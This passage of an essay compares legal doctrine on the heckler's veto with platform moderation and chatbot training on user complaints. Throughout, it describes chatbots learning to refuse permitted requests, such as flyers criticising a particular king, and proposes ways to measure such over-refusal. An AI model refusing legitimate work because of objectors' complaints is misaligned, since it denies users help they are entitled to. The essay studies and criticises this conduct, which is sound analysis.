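No real law or news coverage protects either mayor, and criticising one is no more dangerous than criticising the other, so the complaints would be the only systematic reason for the gap to reverse between the groups. If complaints do cause the gap, a larger penalty should also widen it, at least until the model refuses nearly everything about the protected mayor.

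The researchers should also send harmless requests, such as one for a birthday card to Aldmere's mayor. If the Aldmere group refuses those too, it has learned from the complaints to avoid the name as well as criticism. The researchers could give other copies complaints about refusals as well as answers, to measure how many annoyed requesters offset one objector. They could use the same method to compare a model trained on averaged complaints with one trained under a rule that makes a single objection decisive.

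A positive result would show that complaints can cause unequal refusals, and how large the penalty has to be. It would not show that complaints caused Claude to refuse flyers about the king of Thailand, because outsiders don't know which complaints Anthropic received or how it used them. A developer could test its own model by retraining it without one group's complaints and comparing the two versions' refusals.

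## When may an audience's hostility silence a speaker, and does that law fit AI?

If a developer ran such a test and found that its model had learned to refuse because of one group's complaints, it would still have to decide whether the refusals were wrong. Courts have faced a similar question about street speakers for decades. In a case the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1940, a Jehovah's Witness had played a record attacking Catholicism to willing passers-by in a mostly Catholic neighbourhood. Two of them threatened him, and the state convicted him of inciting a breach of the peace. The Court overturned the conviction because he had not created a "clear and present danger".

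Under that test, if an audience is hostile enough, its reaction becomes the danger that justifies stopping the speaker. The law professor Erwin Chemerinsky points out this weakness in a passage quoted in *Bible Believers v. Wayne County* (2015), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviews the main cases.

### Terminiello and Feiner

In 1946 Arthur Terminiello, a suspended Catholic priest, gave an antisemitic speech in a Chicago auditorium while a crowd outside threw icepicks, bottles and rocks. A jury convicted him of disorderly conduct. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1949 by five votes to four, according to the National Constitution Center. Justice William Douglas wrote that free speech may serve its purpose best when it "stirs people to anger", and that a state needs a far better reason to punish it than annoyance or unrest.

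Two years later, in *Feiner v. New York*, the U.S. Supreme Court let a conviction stand. Irving Feiner had addressed 75 or 80 people through a loudspeaker in Syracuse, New York, one evening in March 1949. According to the decision, the police went to the meeting after someone telephoned to complain. They testified that there was "some pushing, shoving and milling around", and they arrested Feiner when he would not stop speaking. The decision's official summary says that the state convicted him for the reaction his speech "actually engendered", not for its content.

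Justice Hugo Black wrote in dissent that the police had a duty to protect Feiner's right to talk, "even to the extent of arresting the man who threatened to ..." (quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Feiner v. New York*).

The majority also thought that Feiner had gone beyond argument and was inciting a riot, since he seemed to be urging Black people to rise up in arms. Later courts have relied on this part and treated *Feiner* as an incitement case. The Supreme Court has never overruled *Feiner*, but in the 1960s it began to decide similar cases the other way.

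### The civil-rights cases

In *Edwards v. South Carolina* (1963), the Supreme Court reversed the convictions of 187 demonstrators whom police had arrested in Columbia, where 200 to 300 white onlookers had gathered around them. The Court ruled that a state can't make it a crime to express an unpopular view peacefully.

In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), a student leader brought 2,000 people to protest outside a courthouse in Baton Rouge. When he suggested sit-ins at segregated lunch counters, white onlookers jeered. The police dispersed the students with tear gas and arrested the leader the next day. The Court overturned his conviction for breach of the peace, repeating that a state may not deny constitutional rights "simply because of hostility to their assertion or exercise".

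*Gregory v. City of Chicago* (1969) was a harder case because the police had first protected the speakers, as Black wanted. They guarded civil-rights marchers near the mayor's home while bystanders threw rocks and eggs. When a riot seemed close, they ordered the marchers to leave and arrested those who refused. The Court reversed the convictions because nobody had shown that the marchers were disorderly, and because the state had convicted them of demonstrating, not of disobeying the police. It therefore didn't settle whether police who have done their best to protect a peaceful speaker may finally order the speaker to leave.

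An authority can also discourage speech by charging for it. Forsyth County, in Georgia, based its fee for march permits partly on the policing it expected each march to need. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, explains that unpopular groups therefore paid more. The Supreme Court struck down the fee in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), holding that "Listeners' reaction to speech is not a content-neutral basis for regulation". A rule is *content-neutral* if it applies regardless of what the speaker says, as a limit on noise does.

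*Forsyth County*, where a speaker's permit fee could rise with the hostility expected from the audience, is the closest of these cases to a ranking formula. In the earlier example, the software left the essay up but lowered its score for viewers' complaints, which cancelled everything the score had gained from people who valued the essay.

### Two preachers and a school board

In June 2012, a group of evangelists called the Bible Believers carried a pig's head on a spike and signs insulting Islam through an Arab street festival in Dearborn, Michigan. A crowd of mostly teenagers threw bottles, eggs and other debris at them. The sheriff's office had assigned about 50 officers to the festival, 19 of whom were free to go wherever trouble arose. Officers cited one man for throwing a bottle, briefly detained three juveniles and gave three verbal warnings. Then they told the evangelists to leave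 or face a citation for disorderly conduct. The group's video shows the crowd calming down each time officers appeared.

The Sixth Circuit ruled for the evangelists, holding that police must make "bona fide efforts" to protect a speaker before removing him. The officers could have stood nearby, put up a barricade, arrested more of the people throwing things or called for help. Police may still retreat if they risk injury, since they need not "go down with the speaker", a phrase the court took from Kalven. Judge Rogers dissented, believing that the officers had weighed the risks and acted lawfully.

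The majority also warned that officials can nearly always describe a heckler's veto as a way to protect the public or the speaker. Seattle's police had to defend a similar decision after arresting Matthew Meinecke, a street preacher, twice in June 2022. He had read the Bible aloud at a protest over abortion and, two days later, at the city's Pride festival. At the protest, people ripped pages from his Bible, carried him across the street and took one of his shoes. The police took no action against them, but told Meinecke to move and arrested him when he refused.

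In *Meinecke v. City of Seattle* (2024), the city argued that it had only tried to move Meinecke, under an ordinary restriction on the time, place and manner of speech. The Ninth Circuit answered that "incanting" those words does not make an order neutral, and that the police had acted because of the audience's reaction. Even an order to cross the street burdened his speech, because he had come to hand out leaflets and talk to people face to face. The New American, a right-wing magazine, reports that he eventually won a permanent injunction and damages.

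A 2026 case more closely resembles a moderated website. Darbi Boddy had five minutes to address a school board in Xenia, Ohio. She calmly read a text that called the board "failing" and accused the superintendent of cowardice. After 28 seconds, the board's president, Mary Grech, interrupted her and threatened to cut the microphone. Part of the audience then booed. Grech called a recess, took the microphone away and did not offer Boddy her remaining time afterwards.

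The comment period in *Boddy v. Grech* (2026) was a *limited public forum*, in which officials may restrict the subjects discussed but may not favour one viewpoint. The Sixth Circuit held for the first time that an official's actions in such a forum can amount to an unlawful heckler's veto, and that Boddy would probably win. Grech had more control over the audience than a police officer has on the street, because the board's rules allowed her to quiet it.

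The judges also asked whether Grech had used the noise as a pretext to silence a critic. Crawford and Gillespie raised a similar suspicion about flags, which a company can cite to justify removing something it already wants to take down.

Judge John Bush agreed with the ruling and compared the silencing in the case to an older example. In the 1830s the House of Representatives adopted a *gag rule* that set aside every petition about slavery without debate. John Quincy Adams, the former president, got around it by presenting petitions against the rule, and the struggle drew attention to the abolitionists. The rule applied to a whole subject, as a model's training can. But Adams knew what the rule covered, while a chatbot's users usually don't know what its training restricts, so they would find it harder to protest.

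### When the speaker is not peaceful

Warren Balogh took part in the 2017 "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, where protesters and counter-protesters fought. The police did little to stop the violence and then ordered everyone to disperse. Balogh called this a heckler's veto. The Fourth Circuit rejected the claim in *Warren Balogh v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (2024), noting that the doctrine protects peaceful speakers and that the order to disperse covered both sides.

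The court also said that the First Amendment does not oblige police to protect speech amid violence. This is hard to reconcile with the Sixth Circuit's view that an officer may not "sit idly on the sidelines" while a crowd silences someone. Judges are still working out how far police must go to protect a speaker. In March 2026 the Liberty Justice Center (2026) urged another appeals court to rule that New York police could not use a hostile crowd's threats of violence as grounds to arrest a peaceful pastor.

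A related dispute is over who is liable when someone in a crowd commits violence. At a protest in Baton Rouge in 2016, an unidentified person threw a rock or a piece of concrete that badly injured a police officer. The officer sued DeRay Mckesson, a prominent activist who was there, for negligence. In *Ford v. Mckesson* (2026), the Fifth Circuit voted ten to six against rehearing a decision that sends the case to trial. Judge Don Willett, dissenting, predicted that people would hesitate to organise or even attend protests. Judge James Ho replied that the case concerns trespass on a highway, not protest.

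### Schools, England and Europe

American schools have more freedom to act on the reaction they expect. In *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), the Supreme Court sided with pupils suspended for wearing black armbands to protest the Vietnam War. It held that a school may restrict speech if it has good reason to expect substantial disruption or an invasion of other pupils' rights, but that a vague fear of trouble is not enough.

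*Dariano v. Morgan Hill* (2014) shows what this exception can permit. On Cinco de Mayo, a celebration of Mexican heritage, officials at a California high school told pupils wearing American-flag shirts to turn them inside out or go home. A confrontation had occurred the year before, and other pupils had made threats. The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision without requiring the school to deal with those pupils first. Several judges objected that this was a heckler's veto. Ten years later the same court ruled for Meinecke, an adult on a public street. There might similarly be reason for a chatbot made for children to be more cautious than one made for adults.

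English judges reached much the same principle long before *Terminiello*. In the early 1880s, a group calling itself the Skeleton Army violently opposed the Salvation Army's marches through Weston-super-Mare, and local magistrates acted against the marchers. In *Beatty v. Gillbanks* (1882), the High Court ruled that people are not guilty of unlawful assembly for doing something lawful, even if they know it may provoke others to break the law.

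The European Court of Human Rights has gone further and required the state to help speakers. In *Plattform "Ärzte für das Leben" v. Austria* (1988), doctors demonstrated against abortion while opponents shouted them down and threw eggs. The court held that a government must take reasonable and appropriate measures to let a lawful demonstration proceed, though it need not guarantee success, and found that Austria had done enough. By contrast, the Fourth Circuit reads the First Amendment mainly as a limit on what the state itself may do.

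### The working test

Three questions decide most of these cases:

1. **Is the speech itself protected?** American law excludes a few categories. *Incitement* must encourage violence or lawbreaking, and the speaker must intend that result, which must be both imminent and likely. *Fighting words* are insults aimed at an individual that would provoke an average person to retaliate. A crowd's anger can't move speech into either category.
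2. **Did the authority try to protect the speaker first?** It should act against people who break the law before it acts against someone who has not.
3. **Was silencing the speaker the last resort?** The authority has to show that less restrictive measures would have failed.

The Sixth Circuit applied all three to the Bible Believers. The evangelists' speech was offensive but did not encourage violence. The officers hardly tried to control the crowd, and they had obvious alternatives.

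An authority that acts on a prediction has an especially hard time justifying its decision to silence a speaker. Baltimore, fearing violence, refused to let a Catholic media group hold a rally at a city-owned pavilion. A federal court, in a ruling excerpted by Reason, said there was no emergency and found the city was relying on a heckler's veto. X's feed and the reward models used to train chatbots also act on predictions, since they lower the score of a post or an answer before anyone has objected to it.

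### Threats, harassment and unwilling listeners

A complaint can alert an authority to unprotected speech without being the reason the speech is unprotected. The rape threats that Criado-Perez reported on Twitter were wrong because of their content, and would have been just as wrong if she hadn't reported them. Under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a state can punish a threat only if the speaker at least recklessly disregarded the risk that it would seem threatening, so the victim's fear matters but isn't enough by itself.

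Harassment depends more on the recipient. One unwelcome message may be lawful, while 200 sent to someone who has asked the sender to stop may not be. The recipient's objection matters because the sender then knows the messages are unwanted, but it isn't a reason to stop other people from reading the same words.

In *Hill v. Colorado* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that forbade people near a clinic entrance from coming within eight feet of someone, without that person's consent, to protest, hand over a leaflet or offer advice. The Court reasoned that speakers could still get their message across from eight feet away. It distinguished this law from one that would let a single person silence a speaker "even as to willing listeners".

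*Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970) gives individuals even more control over what reaches them. The Court upheld a law that let people stop a company from sending them mail they considered sexually provocative. Householders did not have to persuade an official that the mail was offensive, but each householder's decision affected only their own household.

Muting or blocking an account works like the law in *Rowan*. The user needs no good reason, and everyone else can still read the account. A user who reports a post asks the company to decide for other people as well, so the company has more reason to check whether the complaint is right. If the software counts a mute against the post when deciding what to show everyone else, the user's private choice becomes closer to a veto.

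### Companies have speech rights too

None of this law binds a social network or an AI developer. The First Amendment protects many of companies' decisions about other people's speech. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms could moderate posts, on the grounds that the platforms discriminated against conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis. But the majority said platforms "are making expressive choices" when they use their own standards to decide what a feed will show and in what order.

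The Court left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no company standards. A formula that only counted complaints might fall into this group. Some scholars argue that such software makes predictions and so does not express anything. Brown (2026) disagrees in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that a newspaper editor who tells the staff to print whatever readers find engaging is still making an editorial choice. By the same reasoning, an editor who printed only what nobody would object to would also be making an editorial choice, so an American company may have a constitutional right to let hecklers decide what it publishes.

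In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) also expects courts to strike down many laws that force platforms to moderate differently. Mei regrets this, fearing that free-speech law is becoming "a generalized veto on governance itself". Even New York's law requiring platforms to receive and respond to complaints about "hateful" expression may fail, as Mei argues that a court could see it as forcing companies to endorse the state's moral judgments.

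The First Amendment applies if officials coerce a company. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not pressure private businesses into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. If an official writes to ask a developer to fix a false answer and makes no threat, the request is much harder to challenge. Senator Blackburn's complaint about Gemma concerned a false accusation, so it is a poor example of an official trying to suppress lawful criticism.

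A company's legal right to do something doesn't make it a good idea. Brown quotes the philosopher Matthew Kramer, who thinks that a company running a public forum has a moral duty to respect free expression there. Many people would reject a duty that broad, since it might prevent a company from running a site with strict rules. But the objection to a heckler's veto doesn't depend on that duty, because a company can avoid the veto by applying its own rules regardless of who complains. A recipe site, for example, would be giving in to a heckler's veto if it allowed recipes from every country and then removed one country's recipes because people objected to that country's government.

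Companies often demote posts instead of deleting them. Brown argues that making a post very hard to find can frustrate its author as much as removing it, so it also needs a justification. The Ninth Circuit gave Seattle a similar answer when it said that moving a speaker can burden speech even if he may still speak elsewhere.

Brown adds that nobody is owed a large audience, and that it is harder to call a low score wrong when the software merely predicts that people will find a post dull. X's penalty on predicted reports is an intermediate case, because no moderator has judged the post but it loses points for more than a lack of interest. The argument against the penalty is strongest when the software hides a post from people who would have welcomed it.

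### Does a chatbot need to be a speaker?

Feiner had something to say when the police silenced him, but nobody knows whether a chatbot ever does in that sense. Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. Mei argues that existing law protects AI-generated content, even when it is harmful.

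Brown separates the possible rights of chatbots, their developers and their users. The argument against a heckler's veto can rest on the users' interests alone. A user who asks for a protest flyer intends to publish it, and is therefore a speaker seeking help. A user who asks for the arguments for and against abortion wants to receive information, which is an interest American law also protects.

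In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court based its ruling on the addressees' rights, so it did not matter whether a foreign government had any right to free speech in the United States. Chatbot users' interest in receiving answers likewise doesn't depend on whether the chatbot has rights.

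A chatbot's refusal restricts a requester less than arrest restricted Feiner, because someone who is refused a flyer can still write one and hand it out. The loss is greater for people who rely on the chatbot because they write poorly, are using a second language or have little time. It is also greater for people who don't know enough about a subject to notice what a vague answer leaves out.

### Complaints are speech too

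The people who booed Boddy were expressing an opinion, and so is a user who reports a post. Preventing a heckler's veto by stopping complaints would therefore suppress speech too. The courts let people object loudly and asked officials not to silence the speaker for them. The officials in these cases were at fault for how they responded to the hostility.

This part of the analogy is imperfect because many of the hecklers in the court cases broke the law. Police could arrest the people who attacked Meinecke. Most people who report a post have done nothing wrong, even if they are mistaken, so a company usually has nobody to punish. It can act against people who file knowingly false or automated reports, but otherwise it has to answer the complaint on its merits.

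Complaints can also protect speakers. When a crowd threatens a woman until she stops posting, the crowd is the heckler, and reporting the threats may be her only practical defence. A company that ignored her reports would fail her, much as the officers in Dearborn failed the evangelists by standing back. In Jiménez-Durán's experiment, people who had received an abusive reply were more active on Twitter after someone reported it, which gives this comparison some support. The duty to protect a speaker therefore sometimes requires a company to act quickly on complaints.

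Since the same number of reports could come from the mob or from the woman's friends, the company has to look at what the reported posts say.

### Other places to speak

A person whom one chatbot refuses can open another in seconds, while a speaker ordered off a public street can't easily replace it. In the Oversight Board's test, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and limerick that didn't involve violence, so a user who wanted to criticise the king of Thailand could have used either model at the time. Because of this serious difference from the street cases, the public loses less from one developer's caution than from a police order.

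The Ninth Circuit did not accept Meinecke's ability to speak elsewhere as a reason to silence him, but he was on a public street, where the government has a special duty to let people speak that a private company does not have. The comparison becomes stronger if a company controls most of an audience or if its competitors all avoid the same subjects. Competitors could end up avoiding the same subjects if objectors complain to every developer, or if developers copy each other's caution by training their models on each other's answers.

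Users also need to know that they should look elsewhere. They learn this from an open refusal, but may not from a flyer that quietly praises its target or an essay that leaves out the best argument. The availability of other tools therefore justifies an open refusal better than it justifies an evasive answer.

### What survives without legal force

The legal reasoning carries over unevenly:

| In the court cases | For a platform or chatbot |
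|---|---|
| A crowd's anger does not make protected speech unprotected | Carries over well: the number of complaints does not show that material breaks a rule |
| Police should act against lawbreakers first | Carries over in part: a company can act against false or automated reports, but most objectors have done nothing wrong |
| Unwilling listeners may turn away | Carries over well: an objector can avoid material without removing it for others |
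| Officials need more than a vague fear of disorder | Carries over well: a predicted complaint is weaker evidence than an actual harm |
| Silencing the speaker must be the last resort | Carries over in part: a company can try narrower measures first, but may decide that its own costs matter |
| Government must not favour a viewpoint | Does not carry over as a duty: a company may openly take sides |

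Cost is the hardest of these issues to settle. Courts expected Seattle to call more officers, and would not let Forsyth County charge a speaker for the hostility of others. A small company can't hire unlimited reviewers, and its customers never agreed to pay for other people's speech. It could reasonably refuse to host a type of material that is too expensive to review, if it said so and applied the rule to everyone. It would have a weaker excuse for accepting the material and then removing whichever items drew the most anger.

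Courts could also see why the authorities had acted. In Dearborn, a video showed a deputy chief telling the evangelists that what they said enraged people, and in Seattle, the officers wrote their reasons in their reports. Most chatbot refusals leave no comparable evidence, because a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable and the developer's records of complaints are private. A requester who knows the three questions in the working test might therefore be unable to answer any of them.

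## How can a system use complaints without giving objectors a veto?

A complaint can alert a company to a violation that its staff and software have missed. It becomes a veto when the company treats the complaint itself as the reason to act. Several designs are meant to preserve the alert without giving objectors a veto, but each fails in a different way.

### What a complaint is evidence of

Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 items. Invented complaint rates for three kinds of item give these results:

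| Kind of item | Number | Chance of a complaint | Items that draw one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Contested | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Neither | 8,900 | 0.1% | 9 |

Of the 79 items that people complain about, 20 break the rules, so a complaint has about a 25% chance of being about a violation. It has about a 63% chance of being about contested content. Contested items draw most of the complaints because there are ten times as many of them as violations, even though each one is much less likely to draw a complaint.

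A complaint is still useful evidence, since it raises the chance that an item breaks the rules from 1% to 25%. But if the platform removes every item that draws a complaint, it takes down 59 permitted items along with 20 violations. If reviewers instead check those 79 items against the rules and make the wrong decision 5% of the time, they remove 19 violations and about three permitted items. Either way, the platform misses the 80 violations that nobody reported.

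Counting complaints helps only if people complain independently. Suppose two people see each item and complain at the rates in the table. Both would complain about four violations and two or three contested items, so about 61% of double complaints would be about violations. Now suppose the second viewer of every contested item is a friend who copies the first. Both would then complain about four violations and 50 contested items, so only 7% of double complaints would be about violations.

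Most real complaints also don't point to a violation, at least in the companies' own judgement. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) records about 654,000 notices between January and June 2025 from users in the European Union who said that something on Facebook was illegal. Facebook removed or restricted content in response to 19% of all these notices and 16% of those about defamation.

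Google Maps, where customers review businesses, responded very differently. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), it received about 935,000 legal notices in the same six months, nearly all of them alleging defamation. It took about 919,000 actions against content it judged illegal, and software alone handled two-thirds of the notices. These figures don't show how many of the reviews were really defamatory, or what share of notices succeeded, since one notice can lead to several actions. But they suggest that a complaint is much more likely to succeed against a restaurant review on Maps than against a post on Facebook.

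For legal notices, Meta says that a person makes the first decision and that it applies that decision to any duplicates. This avoids the extra risk of error from reviewing the same post again after every report.

A company can also ask people who complain for better evidence. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), Shim and Jhaver had 2,936 Americans each report a post through one of 54 versions of a reporting form. People thought the process was more transparent if the form displayed the platform's rules, and felt they had more of a say if it had a text box. Shim and Jhaver also suggest letting people highlight the part of a post that they think breaks a rule, which would give a reviewer something specific to check. They measured how fair the forms seemed but did not test whether people reported more accurately.

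### Trusting people who have been right before

Some people's complaints are better evidence than others'. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on the duties of online platforms, lets national authorities name expert organisations as *trusted flaggers*, whose notices get priority. Facebook removed content after 79% of the 401 trusted-flagger notices it counted in the first half of 2025. That figure leaves out 339 notices that Meta could not assign to Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to a removal. The French trusted flagger Point de Contact had a 97% removal rate for the 29,640 notifications it sent to platforms in 2025, according to the EU website Better Internet for Kids. Its rate was highest for child-protection material, which is usually easier to judge than an insult.

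Software can learn which ordinary users to trust. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm called Detective, which sends a few stories to an expert each day. The platform blocks those the expert finds to be fake. Detective compares the expert's verdicts with what each user flagged, and gradually learns how often each user is right.

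Suppose that a fifth of all stories are fake. If someone who is right 90% of the time flags a story, the chance that it is fake rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

If someone who is *wrong* 90% of the time flags it, the same calculation gives about 3%. Once the software has data showing that a user flags mostly true stories, that user's flag becomes a reason to leave a story alone.

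Detective then multiplies each story's chance of being fake by the number of people who have yet to see it, and sends the expert the stories with the highest results. For each user's accuracy, it uses a value picked at random from the range that the user's record still allows, so people with short records occasionally get to prove themselves. If it always used its best estimate, it might rely forever on someone slightly better than chance and never identify another user who is always right.

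In simulations, Detective kept working even when most users were spammers, while a version that trusted everyone equally got worse. The simulations used a real network of friendships among 4,039 Facebook users, but Tschiatschek and colleagues simulated the stories and the flags, and they assumed that the expert was always right.

Real objectors could exploit such a system. Members of a group could report obvious spam for months, earn high scores and then all report the same essay on abortion. A platform could limit this by keeping a separate score for each subject, but few people file enough reports for that. A first-time reporter also has little influence, even when reporting a death threat. And if the rule is vague, the scores measure agreement with the expert rather than accuracy.

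These failures matter a great deal if a trusted person's complaint removes an item automatically, but less if it only moves the item up the review queue.

### Suspending people who abuse the system

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act goes further by requiring platforms to temporarily stop processing notices and appeals from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform must first warn the person and consider at least how many unfounded submissions they made, what share of the total these were, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. If a trusted flagger sends many inaccurate notices, the platform must tell the authority that approved it, which can suspend the flagger's status while it investigates.

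Platforms have rarely used Article 23 against people who file unfounded notices. Meta reported no such suspensions on Facebook for the first half of 2025. Google suspended 67 users for repeatedly filing unfounded legal notices, but 40,355 Google Shopping users for filing unfounded appeals.

The gap was even wider later that year. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that adds up the largest platforms' official figures for July to December 2025, counts 438 suspensions for unfounded notices and 1,654,304 for unfounded appeals. YouTube accounted for more than 90% of the suspensions for appeals. Google's previous report counted suspended appeals about adverts instead of suspended people, so the number of people is probably much lower. Many of these appeals must have concerned adverts and product listings, which have little to do with contested content. Still, platforms have used the rule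 far more against people who appeal decisions than against people who try to get other people's material removed.

Article 23 also works poorly against mass reporting. If 500 people each file one false notice about the same video, none of them has filed false notices frequently. The rule covers notices of illegal content and appeals, so it seems to leave out ordinary reports that a post breaks the company's own rules. Platforms have good reason to be cautious about people who send many failed notices, since they may be troublemakers or targets of persistent harassment.

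### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Another approach counts objections only if they come from people who don't normally agree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes adding context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Software uses the ratings to select which notes everyone sees. Meta modelled its version on X's, according to the paper *Community Notes* (2025).

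Until February 2022 the system used a majority rule. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, describe it as showing a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful. People tended to approve notes by their own side and reject notes by the other, so the larger side had an advantage. X replaced this rule with a *bridging algorithm*, which predicts each rating with the formula

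predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + (*f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ)

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and *f*ₙ is the note's viewpoint. The product of *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after the software has allowed for leniency and viewpoint. According to *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), the software looks for whatever difference in viewpoint best explains how people have voted, without anyone labeling raters as left-wing or right-wing.

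In the original system, described in *Birdwatch* (2022), a note counts as helpful if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Anything in between needs more ratings.

Suppose the baseline is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and they belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. Three notes might then come out as follows:

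| Average rating from the +1 camp | Average rating from the −1 camp | Helpfulness (*i*ₙ) | Note's viewpoint (*f*ₙ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Needs more ratings |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Needs more ratings |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.00 | Shown |

If 900 of 1,000 raters come from the +1 camp, 90% of all raters find the first note helpful, so it would have passed the old rule. Under the new formula its helpfulness is still zero, because the note's viewpoint explains all the votes, and adding more raters from the same camp would not raise it. Real results are less clear-cut, because the software has to estimate all these numbers at once and most people rate only a few notes.

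A platform could apply the same idea to complaints. If a king's admirers want a pamphlet removed and his critics don't, their difference in viewpoint explains the objection, so it would count for less. Both camps would probably object to a threat to burn down a house, so that objection would count. The platform would also have to ask some people who hadn't complained whether the item should stay, because complaints record only opposition. No known study has tested this approach on removals or on a chatbot's training.

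The evidence from Community Notes is encouraging but limited. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the change. Contributors split less neatly into two opposing groups afterwards, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Ten outside evaluators gave later notes a higher average score than earlier ones, but they scored only 80 from each period, so the difference could easily be due to chance. X was also growing and changing in other ways, so the new formula may not have caused all of these differences.

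Agreement is rare and slow. Only about 13% of posts that have at least one note written for them ever display one. Those notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours.

It also matters which action requires agreement. If a platform removes a post only when both camps object, neither camp can silence the other. But if it promotes a post only when both camps like it, either camp can block the promotion of posts the other wants to read. On Community Notes, for example, one camp can keep an accurate note hidden by rating it unhelpful.

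A rule that requires broad agreement can also miss harm that only a few people recognise. Suppose a post contains a coded insult that only 5% of raters, spread evenly across both camps, understand. The other 95% see nothing wrong, so the software treats the post as acceptable to both sides. A separate viewpoint score for the minority might reveal the problem, but X uses only one dimension of viewpoint. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses one to avoid reading too much into sparse data, and expects to add more as the data grow.

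Because the software infers viewpoints from votes, a group could also vote like its opponents for a while and later fake the agreement it needs. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists some of X's defences, including detecting cliques of raters who vote together and waiting for more ratings before finalising a note's status.

### Changing only what the objector sees

An objector who just wants to avoid something doesn't need anyone else's agreement. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh built DIY-MOD, a browser extension described in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2026). Users tell it what they find distressing, and it alters matching posts in their own feed. One interviewee, given the name Rex in the paper, was recovering from binge-eating disorder and had blocked several accounts because friends kept posting pictures of meals. DIY-MOD can blur the food or repaint it in an impressionist style,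 so someone like Rex can still see the people in the picture. It marks every post it has changed, and everyone else sees the original.

In two user studies, people said the tool gave them more control and let them look at posts they would otherwise have avoided. For their initial interviews, the researchers had chosen people with unusually strong sensitivities, including phobias and post-traumatic stress, so most users might not bother to set up such a tool. The researchers also limited the idea to lawful content.

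Personal filtering works when the objector only needs to stop seeing the item. Another interviewee found pregnancy announcements painful after a miscarriage, and hiding them would help her without silencing her friends. Hiding a post would not help a woman whose former partner has published her address, because the danger comes from other people seeing it. Fake sexual images and false accusations of crime also do harm when other people see them. A platform could therefore ask people who report a post whether they want to avoid it or think it endangers someone, and send only the second kind of report to a reviewer. Some people would choose the second answer just to get the post removed, so the reviewer would still have to check the claim.

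Someone who dislikes pamphlets about the king of Thailand can avoid them by not asking a chatbot for one. A complaint about other people's pamphlets needs a reason beyond dislike, such as a false claim or a risk to someone's safety. Stricter settings for a child's or an employer's own assistant would not affect other users.

### Counting what the system withholds

None of these methods shows a company what it has wrongly suppressed, but appeals can reveal some of it. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

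In the first half of 2025, Facebook reversed its decisions far more often for people defending their own posts than for people trying to get a post removed. People who had reported a post that Facebook left up filed about 1.9 million appeals, and Facebook removed the post in 10% of cases. People whose own posts Facebook had removed filed about 2.3 million appeals, and it restored the post in 35%. For adult nudity, the category under which it removed Metzger's *EastEnders* photograph in 2011, it restored 55%.

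These percentages are not error rates, because only some people appeal, and those who do probably have better cases than those who don't. The company also judges its own mistakes. Independent bodies that hear disputes under the Digital Services Act usually side with users, but they handle very few cases and can't force a platform to comply. In the first half of 2025, they ruled at least partly against Google 66 times, and Google reports that it implemented none of those rulings.

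A random sample would give a better estimate of the error rate. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, and reviewers who don't know how many complaints each one drew examine 1,000 of them chosen at random. If they find 80 that broke no rule, the error rate is about 8%, give or take 1.7 percentage points. That implies roughly 8,000 wrongful removals, most of which may never have led to an appeal.

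Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) notes that the company has begun publishing data on the precision of its enforcement. The meaning of such a figure depends on its denominator. Ten million wrongful removals would be 0.01% of 100 billion posts, but 50% of 20 million removals.

For a chatbot, reviewers can take a random sample of requests that the model refused or evaded, with users' private details removed, and decide whether the developer's rules allowed an answer.

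Developers can also use ready-made *over-refusal tests*, which contain safe requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, combines 250 such requests with 200 unsafe ones, so a model can't do well just by answering everything. These tests catch models that react to keywords, but they are worse at catching a model that has learned to avoid a particular king or church, unless the test includes that subject.

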